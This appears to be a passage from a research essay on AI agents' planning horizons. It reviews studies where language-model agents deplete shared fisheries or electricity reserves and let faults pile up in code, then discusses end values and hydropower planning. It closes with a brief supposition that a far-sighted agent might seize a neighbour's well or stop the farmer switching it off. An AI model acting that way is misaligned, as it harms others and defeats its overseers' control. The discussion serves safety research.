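An agent with a constant discount factor can re-plan as often as it likes without changing its plan, as long as nothing unexpected happens, because each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. This stops being true if the agent discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting that psychologists often find in people.

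Designers could build a falling discount rate into an agent by accident. According to Strulik, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2001 that averaging experts' different constant discount rates produces a rate that falls with time. Suppose one designer wants γ = 0.9, another wants γ = 0.99, and they compromise by averaging the weights each would give to future rewards. The combined weight falls by 5.5% over the first step, but by only about 2% a step twenty steps out.

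In the example (again without the threshold), this agent first plans to take 10, 10 and 6.5, then nothing for three steps, and 4.76 a step from then on. The stock would dip to 86 and return to 100 by the seventh step, so the plan would do no lasting harm if the agent followed it. But in the second step the agent makes a new plan, and the steep part of its discounting now starts from there. It ends up taking 10 a step for five steps and 5.1 in the sixth. After that the stock stays at 67.7, and the agent takes 3.2 a step, each time planning to take nothing for the next eight steps.

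Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011), in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, found that this pattern can end in extinction. Their planner, like the agent above, draws the stock down early and intends to let it recover later. If the planner keeps re-optimising, the stock can fall so low that the best plan is to harvest all that is left. Cropper's result suggests why, since a stock near a minimum population takes too long to recover to be worth the wait.

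An earlier paper, *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* (2003), showed that the collapse surprises the planner. The planner never forecasts extinction because it always plans to consume less later, but it never does. Even with an exact model of the fish, its forecast can be wrong because it mispredicts its own decisions. The five-step planner makes the opposite error, always planning large takes and then putting them off.

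Persichina (2022), in *Present Bias in Renewable Resource Management and Agent's Welfare*, proved a related result for an owner who can take only a limited amount in each period, as in the running example. When such an owner re-plans, it takes more than it had planned for that period and is itself worse off over its lifetime.

Both Duncan and colleagues and *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* connect their models to the Peruvian anchovy fishery, which collapsed in the 1970s. The anchovy's dense schools fit this explanation. Scattered fish cost more to catch as they become scarce, which gives them some protection, but dense schools remain cheap to catch. Still, a model that can produce a collapse is weak evidence about what caused a particular one. The anchovy also suffered a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that cuts off the cold, nutrient-rich water the fish depend on.

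A planner that could commit to its first plan would avoid this problem, and Hepburn, Duncan and Papachristodoulou (2010) trace the collapse in their own model to a planner who cannot commit. Strulik instead proposes tying the discount rate to the calendar date. The rate for 2050 is then the same whether the planner decides in 2026 or in 2049, so re-planning changes nothing. The rate still falls over time and eventually drops below any positive growth rate. In Strulik's model the stock never dies out, even if the rate starts very high. That result depends on the owner treating running out as infinitely bad, which rules out emptying the stock before the rate has fallen. An agent that values each unit equally, as in the running example, has no such reason to hold back in the early years.

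## Do today's AI agents neglect slow harms?

The planners in the stock example depleted the stock because someone had given them a short horizon. Most current agents run on large language models, and researchers can't look up how far ahead such an agent takes the consequences of its actions into account. They have to infer it from what the agent does.

In experiments, AI agents have often used up a shared resource or let faults accumulate in a program. A short planning horizon would explain this, but so would poor arithmetic, a failure to coordinate with other agents, or instructions that didn't mention the future. Few of the experiments separate these causes.

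### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock is gone for good. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each a month for all 12 months of a run. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. GovSim has had many successors, including *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

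Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each version. No model kept the resource from running out in every run. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Most of the others emptied the resource within a month or two. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku always did so in the first month. They emptied the lake by taking 20 tons each on average, while taking ten tons a month for a year would have brought them 120 tons each.

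A short horizon is an unlikely explanation for overfishing in GovSim, because the harm comes quickly. Fish left in the water double within a month. By Clark's rule, a sole owner would conserve the fish at any discount factor above 0.5, which means any effective horizon longer than two months.

When agents share the lake, even a patient one has a selfish reason to take a ton of fish now, unless it trusts the others to hold back. If it expects the group to clear the lake next month and split the catch evenly, a ton it leaves in the water will become two tons, but its share of those will be 0.4 tons.

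Some of the evidence points to this lack of trust. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents from talking, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22%. The researchers also added a newcomer, told to maximise its own profit, to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a limit. After that, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

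Other evidence points to poor reasoning. Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without discussion, and no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. This is the closest the study comes to a single-agent control, but it tests one decision at a time, and no agent managed a lake alone for a year. Models that did better on this test, or on questions about how the lake works, also kept the resource alive for longer. This does not show that better reasoning was the cause, since stronger models tend to do better at all of these things.

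### Telling the agents what will happen

If an agent overfishes because it does not foresee the result, telling it the result should help. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Runs lasted four months longer on average.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with newer models added, running each model three times. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all 12 months without the extra sentence. GPT-4o was, if anything, too cautious, catching only 71 of the 120 tons available to each agent. With every other model, the fishery collapsed within about two months.

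The outcome usually depended on the first catch. If the agents took more than 70% of the fish in the first month, the stock typically collapsed within a month or two, and if they took less than half, it lasted the year. The agents made this first catch before they had a chance to talk.

The table gives the average number of months each group lasted. The last column is for a version of the game about household trash.

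| Model | Standard instructions | With the extra sentence | Trash version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | not tested |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

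GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the Llama 3 models went from collapsing early to lasting a full year. An agent that gave no weight to the following month would have had no reason to respond to the sentence, so these agents were not indifferent to the future. It is less clear whether they could have foreseen the collapse unaided, because the sentence also gave the sustainable limit. An agent could have copied that number, or read it as a hint about what the user wanted, without predicting anything.

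In the trash version, five housemates have to take out trash before the house becomes unlivable. The mathematics is the same as in the fishery, yet nearly every model passed, including the two Llama 2 models that the extra sentence had not helped. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. But the models may also have passed without thinking ahead, since an agent that always answers "20 units" would empty the lake in a month but keep the house clean.

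Conversation could also change an agent's behaviour. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It caught 20 tons in the first month while the others caught 10. When they objected, it answered that the lake would not recover if everyone did the same, and cut its catch. Groups with this mix lasted the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three, every run ended in the first month. GPT-4o-mini could evidently follow the argument about the future once the others objected, but it had not used that argument when choosing its first catch.

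### People in the same position

Groups of people have done better than groups of language models in a similar game. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), both kinds of group picked apples from six trees. Apples grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left on the tree, and a tree that lost its last apple disappeared. The researchers told the human players to collect as many apples as they could. A bot that harvested without restraint played alongside every group, and the game occasionally removed apples at random.

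The groups of GPT-4 agents used up all the apples before step 250, while the human groups usually finished with apples and trees left. Talking helped the GPT-4 groups, but they still did worse than the human groups, which did nearly as well in silence as when they could talk. So a lack of communication cannot fully explain the GPT-4 groups' failure.

The human and GPT-4 groups picked apples at similar intervals. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the difference is that people left the last apples on a tree and the GPT-4 agents did not. Leaving the last apple requires understanding that the loss is permanent, but not forecasting far ahead. The GPT-4 agents may not have had the information to understand this, because they worked from a written summary of the map while the people looked at the screen.

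The researchers then made the game four times as long and slowed the regrowth. Human groups kept about 60% of the trees on average. Language models did not play this longer game because their groups had already failed at the shorter one, so it gives no direct comparison between humans and models over long periods.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the strongest models in the GovSim studies are from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents. A more recent experiment tested newer models on a harm that takes longer to arrive.

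### A reserve that empties over twenty rounds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose calculations for four electricity users appeared earlier, also had language models play the users. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in 180 runs, each with four copies of one model. The agents could not talk to each other and did not know that a run would last 24 rounds.

Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours of spare electricity by day and needs 10 at night, so the four users are 11 short every night. They can draw on a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts at 30, the level at which it refills fastest. In the harsher of two scarce settings, it refills by at most 9.17 per round. Each user can also switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of flexible demand. If all four had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour a night, the reserve could have stayed near its starting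 level.

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could refill as fast as the users needed, but ran it down in the scarce settings. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest.

| Model | Milder scarcity | Harsher scarcity | Harsher scarcity, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24% | 46% | 10% |
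| Grok-4.3 | 36% | 58% | 58% |

In the harsher setting, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. This took 14 to 20 rounds on average, depending on the model. They then had to buy expensive electricity from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

Each agent's instructions were to keep its supply going for as long as the run lasted, and included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's capacity "for everyone, including you". The agents were also told the day's expected refill. An agent that assumed the other three were like itself could have multiplied its own shortfall by four and compared the result with that refill. Extra reasoning effort helped only Gemini, and the changes for the other two models were small enough to be chance.

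This looks more like a short horizon than the GovSim results do. The depletion was similar to that caused by calculated users with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. Selfishness alone does not explain it, because the more patient calculated users were also selfish and kept the reserve healthy without talking. But the comparison is simplified, because each calculated user followed one fixed rule throughout.

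Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern, and they do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models. They did not test a single agent with the whole reserve to itself, which would have ruled out a failure to coordinate. The agents also saw only the current state of the reserve, not its earlier levels, so they could not notice that it was falling.

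How much an agent overuses a shared resource may depend a good deal on what it can see. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents compete while drawing on a shared biosphere. Agents that received the biosphere's current level depleted it less. The researchers had falsely told the agents that the biosphere could regrow, so overuse in this game is no evidence of a short horizon. A far-sighted agent with the same belief might also use too much.

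### Technical debt as a stock

Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that a change creates later while meeting today's need. A programmer may copy a block of code instead of reorganising it, or leave a fault in a rarely used function. The program works for now, but the next person to change it has more work to do. Each task adds some debt, and repairs remove some.

Coding agents are a useful comparison with the fishing agents because they do not have to share a resource with others. In the studies below, each agent builds on its own earlier work, so distrust of other users cannot explain the state in which it leaves the code.

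*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add more languages and more kinds of search. The agent starts with an empty folder, sees only the current stage's requirements, and must extend its own program at each later stage. The tests are hidden from it.

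No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with too many branches. Such functions are hard to change safely. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. One function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding branches instead of splitting it up.

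Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written Python programs with public histories. It rose in 53% of the human histories. Per step, it grew about five times as fast in the agents' code, but this probably exaggerates the difference, because a step in a human history is a single saved change, which may be tiny, while each step in the benchmark adds a set of new features.

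The task gave the agents little reason to make their designs flexible. The standard prompt was to solve the problem and keep track of the software packages they used, and no agent knew what the next stage would require. Even an agent with a very long planning horizon would see no benefit in a flexible design if it expected no further changes.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. It cut erosion by 34% to 58% in the three models they tested, so the models could write cleaner code on request. The code started out better, but it usually still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last. The prompt also raised costs and, for two of the three models, lowered the share of stages passed. It contained instructions for writing good code now, but no warning that the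 program would keep growing. Telling the agents about the coming stages would be a closer match to the extra sentence in GovSim.

### Faults or messy code?

Eroded code is a harm only if it makes later work harder. Agents do have more trouble with long sequences of tasks. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 models develop seven existing programs through a series of connected tasks. The best overall score was 38%, compared with more than 80% on isolated tasks. Agents kept adding features but broke older ones faster than they repaired them, and those faults eventually stalled later work. Agents that explored the code and checked their changes with tests accumulated less technical debt.

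An agent may score lower on a sequence of tasks because of the code it inherited or because the later tasks are harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python programs. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own, with the same tests both times.

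Five coding systems, each with two language models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier code. If the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The gap in solving the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, as one would expect if debt accumulates.

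Pan and colleagues then asked what kind of debt was responsible. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code was failing tests from earlier tasks before the new task began. Agents almost never repaired these faults. Only 1.9% of the attempts that started from this failing code ended with all the tests passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started the same tasks from the developers' code.

In the remaining 647 pairs, the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared. Agents succeeded in 56.6% of cases when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. The size and complexity of an agent's earlier changes did not predict when its own code would put it at a disadvantage. So in this study the accumulated harm came from faults, and messy code that worked did no measurable damage.

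This goes against the idea that agents make later work harder by writing badly organised code, but it covers only short sequences. Each sequence had three tasks, and half of the developers' changes involved 17 lines or fewer. A program that gains features for years may suffer from poor structure in ways that three small changes cannot reveal. *SlopCodeBench* uses longer sequences, but it does not give agents a cleaner version of the same program to start from, so it cannot show how much the erosion itself hinders later work.

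The findings of Pan and colleagues also suggest that the neglect consists of failures of skill and instruction, which a longer planning horizon would not obviously fix. An agent whose change fails the current tests has not given up later quality for immediate success, because it failed at the present task too. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at all on the previous task. The agents also could not see the hidden tests, and nobody asked them to repair old faults.

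In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published the design of a longer comparison, which has no results yet. They intend to have agents redo fixes that people made in established software projects before 2021, then compare how fast technical debt grows from release to release in the human and agent versions. They expect the agents' debt to grow faster.

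### An experiment that would isolate the horizon

None of these studies trained agents with different horizons and kept everything else the same. An experiment could do this by training several copies of one language model to manage a stock, with the same instructions and rewards but different discount factors. Each agent would have its own stock, which would rule out coordination problems. Training runs would have to last long enough for a stock to run out, since otherwise no agent would experience the harm.

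Clark's rule predicts the γ below which agents should use up the stock, and this threshold should move when the researchers change the growth rate. If the agents' behaviour changed at roughly the predicted thresholds, the horizon would be the likely cause. If agents at every γ used up the stock, the researchers would have to look for another cause.

Before each run, the researchers should also ask the agent to forecast the stock under heavy use and under light use. If it gets the forecast right and drains the stock anyway, they could add the forecast to its instructions and run it again. The results would show whether the agent cannot predict the loss, does not try to predict it, or gives it too little weight.

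The stock would need a neutral name, because language models have read a lot about overfishing and might spare "fish" out of habit while draining an unlabelled quantity with the same growth rate. The contrast between the lake and the trash suggests that wording can matter as much as arithmetic. The researchers could then give the trained agents a stock they had never encountered, such as the faults in a program, to test whether a short horizon learned on one task carries over to another.

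## Can an agent look far ahead only at what it can forecast?

If a short horizon makes an agent neglect slow harms, its designers can address this without giving it a long horizon for everything. They can set the horizon according to how good the world model is. They can also keep the planning window short and assign a value to what the agent leaves behind when the window ends, as hydropower companies have done with their reservoirs for decades.

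### A different horizon for each situation

A world model can be accurate in some situations and useless in others. A robot's model may accurately predict how its arm moves through empty space but not what happens when the arm hits a box. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn where its model goes wrong. The agent measures the distance between the state its model predicted and the state that actually followed. It treats these distances as rewards and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate how much error will build up over the next few steps from any state.

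To judge how good a state is, the agent runs its model forward zero to five steps, each time adding a learned estimate of all later rewards. It averages the six results, giving less weight to run lengths with a larger expected error. The discount factor stays the same however long the agent relies on the model before switching to the learned estimate.

One test used a maze of four rooms and a model that was exact in three rooms but picked the next position at random in the fourth. The agent stopped using the model in the fourth room and kept using it elsewhere. It learned faster than an agent without a model, while an agent that always ran the model for a fixed number of steps failed to learn. When the agent had to learn its model during the task, the method brought no improvement until Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of the data with the smallest estimated errors.

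The pump agent has a different problem, because it knows its water balance but cannot predict the price of wheat. A second paper on short horizons by Lefebvre and Durand (2025), *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, comes closer to this case. It separates states, which the agent's actions change, from inputs, which affect the results but change on their own. On the farm, the water level is a state, and rain and wheat prices are inputs. The paper assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the states and what it will earn, so only its forecast of the inputs can be wrong.

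Under that assumption, the planning loss has this limit:

loss ≤ R_max × (γ_Bw − γ) / ((1 − γ_Bw)(1 − γ)) + γ / (1 − γ) × E × D

The first term is the familiar loss from short-sightedness, with the Blackwell discount factor γ_Bw as the long horizon. In the second, E is the largest error in the predicted odds of the next input, and D limits how much difference the input can make to the agent's present and future rewards. Because E and D are multiplied, a bad forecast does little harm if the input hardly matters. If rain and wheat prices barely affected the farm's earnings, the agent could plan far ahead however badly it predicted them. But E and D both describe the worst case, so a single dramatic input can make the limit large for every situation.

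Lefebvre and Durand then let the discount factor γ depend on the input. They proved that the best discount factors for two inputs differ by at most √(8d/μ), where d measures how different the inputs' long-run effects are and μ measures how sharply the loss rises as γ moves away from its best value. Inputs with similar long-run effects should therefore have similar horizons. The theorem doesn't give the best horizon for any input, and since two discount factors can never differ by more than 1, the bound is informative only when μ is more than eight times d.

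In the main experiment, agents balanced a pole on a moving cart. Their reward per step was 0.5 in a safe zone in the middle, 1.25 in a high-reward zone to one side, and -0.25 elsewhere. For some inputs the high-reward zone stayed put, and for others it switched sides on nine steps out of ten. The agents planned as if it never moved. Agents with longer horizons did better when the zone stayed put, because they gave up some reward at first to reach it, but they could do extremely badly when it kept switching.

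In this experiment, the best horizon depended on the input, but each agent had one fixed discount factor, between 0.92 and 0.99. An agent that switched horizons as the input changed would still have only one at any moment. Suppose the pump agent used γ = 0.999 while the wheat market was calm and γ = 0.9 while it was turbulent. It would count the €50,000 crop loss 100 days away as about €45,200 on a calm day and €1.33 on a turbulent one, although nothing about the well had changed.

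### Measuring how far to trust a model

Any method that adjusts the planning horizon to the model needs a measure of the model's quality, and a common one is how well the model predicts the next step. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that this can be a poor guide to long-range planning. Singh rebuilt a published world model for a simple task, moving a dot to a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door, and compared three versions of it. A prediction error of 1 means that a model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves. Goals were either 25 (near) or 100 (far) video frames ahead in a recorded run.

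| Version | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first attempt | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| The original developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | none | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Models that predicted a single step more accurately also planned better for near goals. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. The two more accurate models tended to overshoot, and after 50 steps they were on average further from the far goals than a dot that had moved at random.

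Singh suggests that a sharper forecast may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this. The difference could instead come from the models' inputs, since the least accurate model received one past frame at a time and the other two received three. With one training run per version and 50 goals per test, the study is too small to justify preferring inaccurate models. It does show that setting the horizon by one-step accuracy could give the longest horizon to a model that plans badly at that range. Xiao and colleagues' method adds up one-step errors, so it may have the same problem.

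### Pricing what the planner leaves behind

An end value can single out one quantity, which a varying horizon cannot do. The earlier five-step planner ran its stock down from 100 to 37.2 and was left with 1.77 a step. The designers now keep its window and model the same but penalize it one unit for each unit the stock is below 100 when the window ends.

A unit taken in the last step of the window earns 1 and adds 1.05 to the charge, because it would have grown by 5% before the window closed. A unit taken in the first step adds 1.05^5, or 1.28. Taking a unit that leaves the final stock below 100 therefore always adds more to the charge than it earns, so the planner takes only what regrows, which is 4.76 a step. This is the steady plan that overtook the five-step planner at step 26, and the charged planner finds it while looking only five steps ahead. In the version where a stock below 50 stops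 regrowing, the charged planner never brings the stock near that threshold.

The outcome depends partly on the rule that the stock cannot exceed 100. Without that ceiling, the planner would do better still, in a roundabout way:

1. An untouched stock of 100 would reach 127.6 by the end of the window, which is 27.6 more than the planner has to leave.
2. Late takes use up the least of this surplus. Taking 10 in the fifth step uses 10.5, taking 10 in the fourth uses 11.0, and taking 5.3 in the third uses the rest. The planner therefore takes nothing in the first step.
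3. At the next step it plans again and postpones again. It waits three steps in all, while the stock grows to 115.8.
4. By then the surplus is more than four full takes can use. Those four takes, planned for the second to fifth steps of the window, use 10 × (1.05 + 1.1025 + 1.1576 + 1.2155), or 45.3 units.
5. To end the window at 100, the planner must leave (100 + 45.3) ÷ 1.2763, or 113.8, after the present take. It takes the difference, 1.95.
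6. The 113.8 grows to 119.5 by the next step. From then on the planner takes 5.69 at every step and leaves 113.8.

The stock settles above the target of 100 because the planner keeps planning four heavy takes and never carries them out. The same postponement left the last 37.2 units untaken when there was no charge.

The designers can get the end value somewhat wrong without doing much harm. The next table uses the ceiling of 100 again.

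| Charge per missing unit | Stock level below which the charge applies | Where the stock settles | Take per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 37.2 | 1.77 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 37.2 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 4.76 |
| 1 | 60 | 86.6 | 4.12 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 4.76 |

A level of 60 instead of 100 reduces the planner's yield by only about an eighth. But a charge of 0.75 has no effect, because the total charge for even a unit taken in the first step is then less than the 1 that unit earns. The charge starts to change the plan at 1 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.78. Too high a charge can also do damage. If the stock did not regrow, any charge above 1 would stop the planner from taking anything.

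### The price of stored water

The water behind a hydropower dam costs nothing, but the company can send it through the turbines only once. *Evaluation of Methods for Long-term Hydropower Planning in Electricity Market Models* (Nycander and Böhlmark, 2025) defines the water value as the expected worth of the last unit of stored energy, given how full the reservoirs are and the time of year. A planner that looks one week ahead uses this figure to value the water left at the end of the week, and releases water only when the electricity is worth more now.

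Helseth and de Melo (2020), in *Scheduling Toolchains in Hydro-Dominated Systems*, describe how Norway and Brazil calculate such values. Some reservoirs in both countries can hold several years' inflow, so a plan has to cover years. It also has to set the output of power stations hour by hour. No single model can do both in the time available, so the Brazilian system operator runs three models in a chain.

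| Model | How far it looks ahead | Shortest time step | How often the operator runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWAVE | 5 years | 1 month | Monthly |
| DECOMP | 2 months | 1 week | Weekly |
| DESSEM | Up to 1 week | Half an hour | Daily |

NEWAVE leaves out most of the detail, merging the country's reservoirs into 12 large ones. It calculates how the cost of meeting future demand depends on the water in them. DECOMP uses this cost as the end value of its two-month plan, then calculates a more detailed end value for DESSEM, the daily model. DESSEM can thus account for a dry season two years away without forecasting anything beyond the week.

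In Norway each producer plans for itself. A long-term model forecasts electricity prices three to five years ahead. The producer feeds these forecasts into a model of its own rivers, which values the stored water for use in a detailed short-term model. SINTEF's *Efficient hydropower production scheduling creates value*, a page by the Norwegian research institute that develops these models, reports that most Nordic producers use all three.

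A planner can also receive a target instead of a price. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) contrasts a hard limit on how much water must remain at the end of the day with a water value, which lets the planner use more if the electricity price justifies it. According to Helseth and de Melo, prices are better in theory. Fixed volumes and penalties are often too cautious or too rigid, and they need a lot of tuning.

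Brazil's history shows why it matters what the end value counts. Until 1979 its planners required supply to survive the worst inflows on record. They then switched to a model that treated 50 major reservoirs as one and minimised the expected cost, with a high price for rationing. NEWAVE, the model the operator has used since 2000, at first also minimised the expected cost. The operator found that this could leave the system in an unacceptable state. Averaging over many possible years had given too little weight to shortages in bad ones, so the developers gave extra weight to the most expensive scenarios.

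### When the price is wrong

*Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* (2021) explains how a wrong water value affects a producer's decisions. If the value is too low, the producer generates too much and sells the excess. If it is too high, the producer saves water and buys electricity to meet its commitments.

Nycander and Böhlmark, who work for the Swedish grid operator, saw both errors in widely used software. They simulated a small two-region power system modelled on Sweden's and tested three methods of running it. Two were EMPS and BID3, the market models that Nordic grid operators and large producers use most. The third steered the reservoirs towards their average level for the time of year. They prepared each method's end values from 35 possible years of inflow, then ran the system through 100 others, one week at a time.

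| Method | Error in the end value | Cost per megawatt-hour before tuning | Cost after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPS | Water value too low | €15.37 | €12.72 |
| Target level | Target too low | €13.87 | €12.69 |
| BID3 | Water value too high | €13.25 | €12.24 |

With EMPS, the reservoirs ran too low in winter and the system had to cut off some customers. The cuts came to less than 0.1% of yearly demand but accounted for about a fifth of the cost, because the researchers valued unserved electricity at €5,000 per megawatt-hour. With BID3, the system never cut anyone off, but it held back water and burned fuel unnecessarily. The target levels were too low because the researchers had derived them from a calculation that used all future inflows as input. A planner who knows future inflows can safely empty a reservoir further than one who doesn't.

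Tuning brought the three methods within €0.50 of each other. Nycander and Böhlmark tuned EMPS and the target method on the same 100 years they used to report the final costs, so the improvement may be smaller in new years. They could also simulate the system for a century. A designer without such a simulator has no easy way to notice that an end value is wrong, and the planner will keep using it in every new plan.

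### Detailed steps first, coarse steps later

A planner can also look further ahead by using a simpler model for the later steps. Brüdigam, Teutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Combined Robust and Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Models of Different Granularity*, simulated a robot that had to overtake a moving obstacle before the road narrowed. The robot planned 20 steps of 0.2 seconds each. For the first seven, it used a detailed model of its position and speed, and its plan had to be safe against every disturbance within set limits. For the other 13, it used a coarse model that tracked only position, and each step had to be safe with a probability of 80%.

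The robot passed the obstacle in all 100 simulations, both when it used the coarse model and when it used the detailed model for all 20 steps. Using the coarse model cut the computing time by 27%. When the plan had to be safe against every disturbance for all 20 steps, the robot did not pass the obstacle in any of 100 attempts. It stopped before the narrow stretch because it could not rule out a collision there. An agent that plans far ahead and insists on certainty at every distance may do nothing useful.

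Brüdigam and colleagues gave the coarse model larger random errors than the detailed one, so their experiment does not show that coarse quantities are easier to predict. The coarse model's advantage was speed. Even so, the calculation took over two seconds on average for each 0.2-second step, which is too slow for a real robot. The researchers also leave open how to choose a suitable coarse model.

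### One long jump or many short steps

To forecast a coarse quantity far ahead, designers can train a model to predict the distant state directly, or to predict a nearer one and repeat. A single jump avoids compounding error but can be harder to learn. *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations* (Spitzer, Abati and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five simulated physical systems. The models received only the large-scale pattern in each system, though hidden small-scale details also affected what happened next. For every pattern in the final test, the researchers simulated 10,000 futures with different hidden details, then measured how far each model's range of forecasts was from the range of those futures.

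| System | Error of the best single-jump model | Error with several steps | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 56.3 | 16.3 | 10 |
| Rotating, layered fluid | 118.6 | 51.2 | 10 |
| Waves in an uneven medium | 115.9 | 36.7 | 5 |
| Waves with a nonlinear restoring force | 92.4 | 16.2 | 20 |
| Substance carried by a steady flow | 7.9 | 75 | 40 |

Forecasting in several steps beat a single jump in four systems, though more steps were not always better. In the fifth system, every added step made the forecast worse. A single jump is easy to learn there because the distant state depends on the present one in a simple way and the uncertainty is the same whatever the starting pattern.

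Forecasting in too many steps does harm because the model loses information between steps. Suppose a season is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the well gains 20 cubic metres a day in a dry season and 40 in a wet one. The pump agent takes 80 a day, and its model's only input is the water level. After 60 days, the well will hold either 1,400 cubic metres or 2,600. A model that draws dry or wet afresh for each day will forecast about 2,000, give or take 80. The average is right, but the range excludes both levels the well could reach. Forecasting all 60 days in one step would keep both possibilities.

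Spitzer and colleagues proved, for a simplified system, that the best number of steps falls as the hidden details have more influence and rises as the future depends on the present in a more complicated way. A well with a known water balance is closer to the steady flow than to the swirling fluid, so a direct forecast of its level is a reasonable choice. Their models only made forecasts, and no agent acted on the results. An agent would need a jump model that also predicts the effect of pumping less, and pumping records may contain few examples of that.

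### Choosing what to price

All the end values above cover only the quantities that somebody chose to include. Merging several reservoirs into one gives an exact answer only if the operator can run them so that none overflows before all are full and none runs dry before all are empty. Real reservoirs often don't meet this condition. Brazil's planners raised the number of merged reservoirs in NEWAVE from 4 to 12, mainly to reflect differences between river basins. Helseth and de Melo also note that information in both countries' chains flows only from the long-term models to the short-term ones. If a problem keeps appearing in the daily model but the five-year model leaves it out, nothing in the chain corrects the price.

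NEWAVE's cost function depends on the stored water, recent inflows and the scheduled output of gas-fired plants. It gives no value to the fish below a dam, so regulators have to protect them with separate rules.

Penalizing an agent for one harm can make a neglected harm worse. Irrigation water leaves salt in the soil, and farmers in dry regions occasionally apply extra water to wash it below the roots. If the designers penalize the pump agent for drawing down the well but not for letting salt build up, it will save water by skipping the washing. The well will stay full, but salt will slowly make the fields useless.

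## Can concern for slow harms be restored without giving the agent a reason to seek power?

A longer horizon would give the pump agent a reason to save water. It could also give the agent a reason to take over the neighbour's well, or to stop the farmer from switching the agent off. Safety researchers want short horizons because resources, continued operation and freedom from interference bring most of their benefit later.

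### Why power pays off late

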